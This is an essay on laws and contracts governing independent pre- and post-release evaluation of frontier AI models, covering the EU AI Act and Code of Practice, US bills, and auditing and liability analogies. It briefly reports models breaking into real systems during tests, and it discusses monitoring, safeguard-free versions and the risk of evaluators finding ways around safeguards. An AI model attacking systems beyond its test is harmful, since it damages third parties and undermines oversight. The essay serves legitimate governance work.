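A law could let outsiders test a model before release without bargaining for access. The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act lets the European Commission test a general-purpose model without the developer's consent, and a code of practice under the Act describes what other outside evaluators should get. California and New York considered requiring audits but left the requirement out of the frontier-AI laws they passed in 2025.

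### What the EU Code requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them a year later. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code's safety chapter, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed. Meta declined to sign any part of the Code.

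The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Before release, a signatory must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risks, with two exceptions. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no difference that would make it more dangerous.

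2. The developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new flagship model will rarely qualify for the first exception, because developers release flagships to beat earlier scores. The exception matters more for smaller and cheaper versions. Its weakness is that a model already on sale before the Code came out can serve as the reference, even if no outsider ever tested it.

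The second exception could cause more trouble, because the chapter doesn't say whether a developer's own terms count against it when it has searched for an evaluator and failed to appoint one. For example, a developer might insist on a veto over publication, and every qualified evaluator might refuse. The developer would then have to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the AI Office could reject the justification.

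Evaluators should get whatever access suits the risk and the method. That may include the model's internal activity, its reasoning traces and a version with the fewest safeguards. They should also get relevant information about training data and earlier test results, enough time and computing power, and engineering help.

In return, evaluators need their own security protocols and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they receive. The chapter also calls for background checks on people who might gain access to the weights of an unreleased model.

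The Code's ban on storing or analysing evaluators' test data without permission protects test questions better than the zero-retention settings that some developers offer voluntarily. But it also makes it harder for developers to discover that a model broke into real systems during a test, which the drafters may not have foreseen. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching stored test runs. A signatory would need permission to search an outside evaluator's runs in the same way, and might have kept nothing to search. Evaluators could solve this with contracts that permit automated monitoring only for attacks on real systems.

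### Better terms after release

The chapter also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to each released model, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. This access includes reasoning traces and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. Signatories choose the evaluators but must publish their selection criteria.

| Subject | Evaluators before release | Selected evaluators after release |
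|---|---|---|
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | No minimum |
| Developer's use of test data | No storage or analysis without permission | Only to assess and reduce systemic risk, with no training on it without permission |
| Developer's power to delay publication | No stated limit | Normally 30 business days at most |
| Retaliation for testing or publishing | No specific rule | Forbidden if the evaluator meets the conditions |
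| Evaluator's fee | No rule | No rule |

The conditions for protection are reasonable. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing would materially increase the risk. This is much closer to a safe harbour than anything in American law, though it doesn't clearly cover a stranger who simply opens an account.

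Evaluators who arrive after release get the firmer right to publish. This is odd, because delaying publication does more harm before release, when a finding could still change the developer's decision.

The chapter deals only indirectly with publication of tests done before release. Each signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report, normally by the time it releases the model, redacted only where national security laws require it. The Model Report must include any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as this respects existing confidentiality obligations and lets the evaluators "maintain control over the publication of their findings".

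Those words probably mean that a developer can't use the Model Report to publish an evaluator's work against the evaluator's wishes, though they could be read as giving the evaluator a right to publish. An approval right in an existing contract is itself a confidentiality obligation, so OpenAI's published supplier clauses could still apply. An evaluator's best counter-argument is the chapter's definition of independence, which requires freedom from the developer's control in reaching conclusions. OpenAI would reply that its veto affects only who hears the conclusions, not their content.

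The AI Office learns far more than the public. It must receive a description of the evaluators' access, either from the developer or from the evaluators. The public gets a summary of the Model Report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary.

### Tests the developer can't refuse

*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can do this to check a developer's compliance when the information it requested was insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

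*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* added the details in July 2026. The European Commission can demand source code, weights and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging of the Commission's activity as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. No evaluator under a voluntary agreement has terms like these. Switching off the logs carries the same risk as the Code's ban on storing test data, so the Commission will need its own monitoring if it gives a model hacking tasks.

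When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, as well as the expert's contracts with the developer or any competitor over at least the previous 12 months. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert, which matters because nearly every group with experience of testing frontier models has worked with a frontier developer. The developer can object to an expert but can't veto one.

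Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code, to request only the data they strictly need, and to delete it when they no longer need it. Experts must also respect Article 339 of the EU's founding treaty, under which the duty of professional secrecy continues after the job ends. EU law could therefore bind an expert to secrecy for longer than OpenAI's researcher agreement, under which the duty ends after two years for anything that isn't a trade secret.

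The European Commission's rules on evaluations don't address whether experts may publish their own findings or how much they are paid. The rules let the Commission hire experts through public procurement, so it can presumably pay them. They don't provide for an indemnity. The EU must compensate people for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their duties, but a victim might have to argue in court over whether an outside expert counts as staff. An expert who accepts an appointment would do well to settle liability in the contract.

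The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2, 2026, and no completed evaluation appears to be public. Staffing may limit its ability to carry out evaluations. When the Code came out, the chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter backed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people.

### Matching security to access

The Code requires "adequate" and "appropriate" access but leaves companies and regulators to define those terms. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, which they tie to the Code's standards of "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative". The lowest level gives evaluators at least 20 business days, reasoning traces and a version of the model without safeguards. The one-week tests they found at Anthropic would be too short to meet even that level.

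Security is the usual reason for giving evaluators less access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the risk of each type of access as low, medium or high. They work with RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. They adopted the other paper's three levels, so the two can be combined roughly as follows.

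| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might suit | Risks rated high | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompts and answers, reasoning traces, version without safeguards, basic information | Minor updates and low-risk models | Ways around safeguards | A limited test period and an agreed procedure for disclosing flaws |
| 2 | Also custom retraining, word probabilities, details of the company's own tests | Large jumps in ability | Tampering with the model, access that outlasts the test | Retraining in an isolated environment, credentials that expire automatically |
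| 3 | Also full internal activity and detailed training information | Release decisions that depend on the result | Theft or accidental exposure of the model | Secure hardware that allows no export, staff screening, session logs |

The papers seem to disagree about the middle level of access. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer it today without significant security risk, but Hurel and colleagues place retraining at this level and rate access that can change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind. The disagreement shrinks if the evaluator retrains a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, because a saboteur could then ruin the copy but not the product.

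Security is a weaker reason for strict terms at the lowest level of access, because any customer can look for ways around a model's safeguards once it is on sale. An evaluator who gets the same access a month early adds some risk, but hardly enough to justify a permanent veto over publication. Access to the model's raw reasoning or to a version without safeguards needs more care, because customers never get either.

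Hurel and colleagues also list contract terms. Evaluators would destroy data after the test and report dangerous abilities to the developer within a set number of hours. Developers and evaluators would agree on liability waivers for good-faith research. The list is useful but includes no right to publish, and a waiver wouldn't bind third parties.

The data-destruction term also needs an exception. An evaluator that has destroyed its transcripts can't defend its report if the developer disputes it, or show a court what happened if a test goes wrong. The evaluator could instead keep a sealed copy on the developer's premises or with a neutral custodian.

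### American audits and verifiers

California's legislature passed the strongest American audit rule in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. From 2026, it would have required each covered developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer was complying with the law. The auditor would have seen unredacted material. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and let the state's Attorney General see the full version. An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in the report would have committed an offence.

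Under SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies for renewable three-year terms to set safety requirements and certify AI models. The bill called them multistakeholder regulatory organisations, but supporters now usually call them independent verification organisations. The bodies would have reported annually to the legislature and the Attorney General, who could have withdrawn their licences.

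The scheme was voluntary, so the bill offered developers a reward for joining. Certification would have given them a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage caused by a certified model. The reward was large, and it could easily have weakened certification. Developers would have chosen and paid their own certifiers, so a strict certifier might have lost clients to a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence would have discouraged leniency only if the Attorney General had enough staff to detect it. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that year.

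An earlier version of California's SB 53 required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. The enacted law requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to state to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. New York legislators also removed an annual audit requirement from the RAISE Act before passing it.

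U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would bar developers from deploying them without taking part in the testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The VET AI Act, a milder bill from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assurance and convene a committee on evaluators' qualifications. Neither bill appears to have become law.

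| Proposal | Developer's benefit | Duty on the outside body | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | No legal defence | Audit honestly under state rules | Attorney General in full, public in redacted form |
| SB 813 as introduced | Defence against injury and property claims | Meet licence terms and monitor certified models | Attorney General and legislature, through annual reports |
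| SB 53 as enacted | No legal defence | None | Public learns how far outsiders took part |
| Risk Evaluation Act | Permission to deploy | The government runs the tests | Department of Energy, which reports to Congress |

Of these proposals, SB 1047 had the best terms for the public. The auditor wouldn't have had to negotiate for access or publication, and the Attorney General could have checked whether the redactions were fair. But the audit would have covered only compliance with that law, so an auditor who found an unexpected danger outside its scope might have had no place to report it.

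### Evaluators inside companies

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation for frontier developers that included placing evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic already gives METR such access by agreement. The main advantage of a law is that a company couldn't end the access after a report it disliked.

A law compelling access would also need a rule on who controls redactions to evaluators' reports, since Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence even under the new access terms. Without such a rule, evaluators could learn a great deal but be able to tell the public little of it.

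American regulators already station staff inside companies in two industries, banking and nuclear power. Bank examiners work full-time at the largest banks, but their findings are confidential, and a bank generally may not disclose them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and publishes most of its inspection reports, except for security details. Regulators keep bank findings secret partly because bad news can cause a run on a bank. A bad report on an AI model wouldn't have that effect, so the nuclear rule seems the better one to copy.

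### The comparison with financial auditing

Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing as a precedent for frontier AI auditing, which would examine whole companies and not only their models. Auditors would look at training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff. A few members of the team could read the most sensitive material on site under a stricter NDA, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

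They define four levels of assurance based on how much the auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level. At the highest level, which isn't yet feasible, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

Most of the independence rules for American financial auditors come from the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron. The act bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and makes the board's audit committee, not management, responsible for hiring them. If one of an accounting firm's auditors becomes chief executive or finance chief of a company they audited, the firm can't audit that company for a year. A public body inspects the auditors and can ban them.

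Brundage and colleagues propose similar rules for AI. People would have to wait before moving between companies and auditors. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards with government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Of these proposals, standard terms would affect contracts in this field the most, since an evaluator could refuse to give a company a veto without worrying that a competitor would agree to one.

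Another finance rule worth copying makes it illegal for a listed company's officers or directors to mislead its auditor. A similar rule for AI would help evaluators such as METR, which often can't verify developers' answers. SB 53 may already protect evaluators to some extent, because it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and doesn't limit the ban to public statements.

The other rule applies when an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company's board fails to deal with it. The auditor reports this formally to the board, which then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission. If the board misses that deadline, the auditor must tell the Commission. Private parties cannot sue the auditor over what the report contains. Many current AI evaluation contracts give evaluators no clear way to warn a regulator about an unreleased model, and an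 equivalent rule for AI would provide one.

The comparison with financial auditing has limits. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an auditor examines a fixed set of books for a defined period, while an AI system changes constantly and can answer the same question differently on different days. Accountants also have agreed standards to test against. Because AI systems change, Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding and have it lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

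### Would liability drive evaluators out?

Fathom, a nonprofit that backed SB 813, argues that open-ended liability discourages people from becoming evaluators. If a model passes an evaluation and later hurts someone, nobody knows whether the evaluator, the developer or the company using the model is responsible. Insurers have little basis for pricing the risk. A small group that charges a few hundred thousand dollars for a test could face claims from millions of users.

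Judges have had the same worry about accountants. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for negligence, warning of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The court still allowed claims against auditors for fraud.

Credit-rating agencies provide better evidence that liability can drive providers out of a market. In July 2010 Congress repealed a rule that had shielded them from liability as experts when companies quoted their ratings in securities offering documents. The main agencies immediately refused to let companies quote the ratings. Some bonds backed by loans legally needed a quoted rating, so companies couldn't sell them. Within days the regulator waived the requirement, and it later made the waiver indefinite. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators than finance has analysts,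 and if they all declined, a law requiring an outside evaluation before release would run into the same problem.

Fathom replies that evaluators need clear liability, not immunity, and that nobody should escape the consequences of shoddy work. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose safe harbours only for auditors who follow established good practice, and want to avoid a "liability gap". A legislature could easily create such a gap by accident. Suppose a certified chatbot gives advice that costs a user $2 million in medical bills and lost earnings. If certification protects the developer and a safe harbour protects the certifier, the user collects nothing from either. A legislature that grants one of these protections should be very reluctant to grant the other.

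Auditing has survived with substantial liability because the law limits that liability. When an American company sells securities using false accounts, investors can sue the auditor who certified them, but the auditor has a defence if it investigated reasonably. Germany caps what an auditor of a listed company owes the company for simple negligence at €16 million, with no cap for intentional or grossly negligent breaches. A lower cap of this kind, with compulsory insurance up to that amount, would suit AI evaluators. They would still have a reason to be careful, and insurers could price the risk.

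The rules should also treat a mistaken opinion differently from an accident during a test. Missing a dangerous ability despite competent work is the kind of error that happens often in a young science, and holding evaluators liable for it would mostly lead them to write vaguer reports. But an evaluator that lets a model attack a third party's server has caused the harm itself. The server's owner never agreed to take part in the research and should be able to recover the full loss, whatever limits the law sets on claims over the evaluator's opinions.
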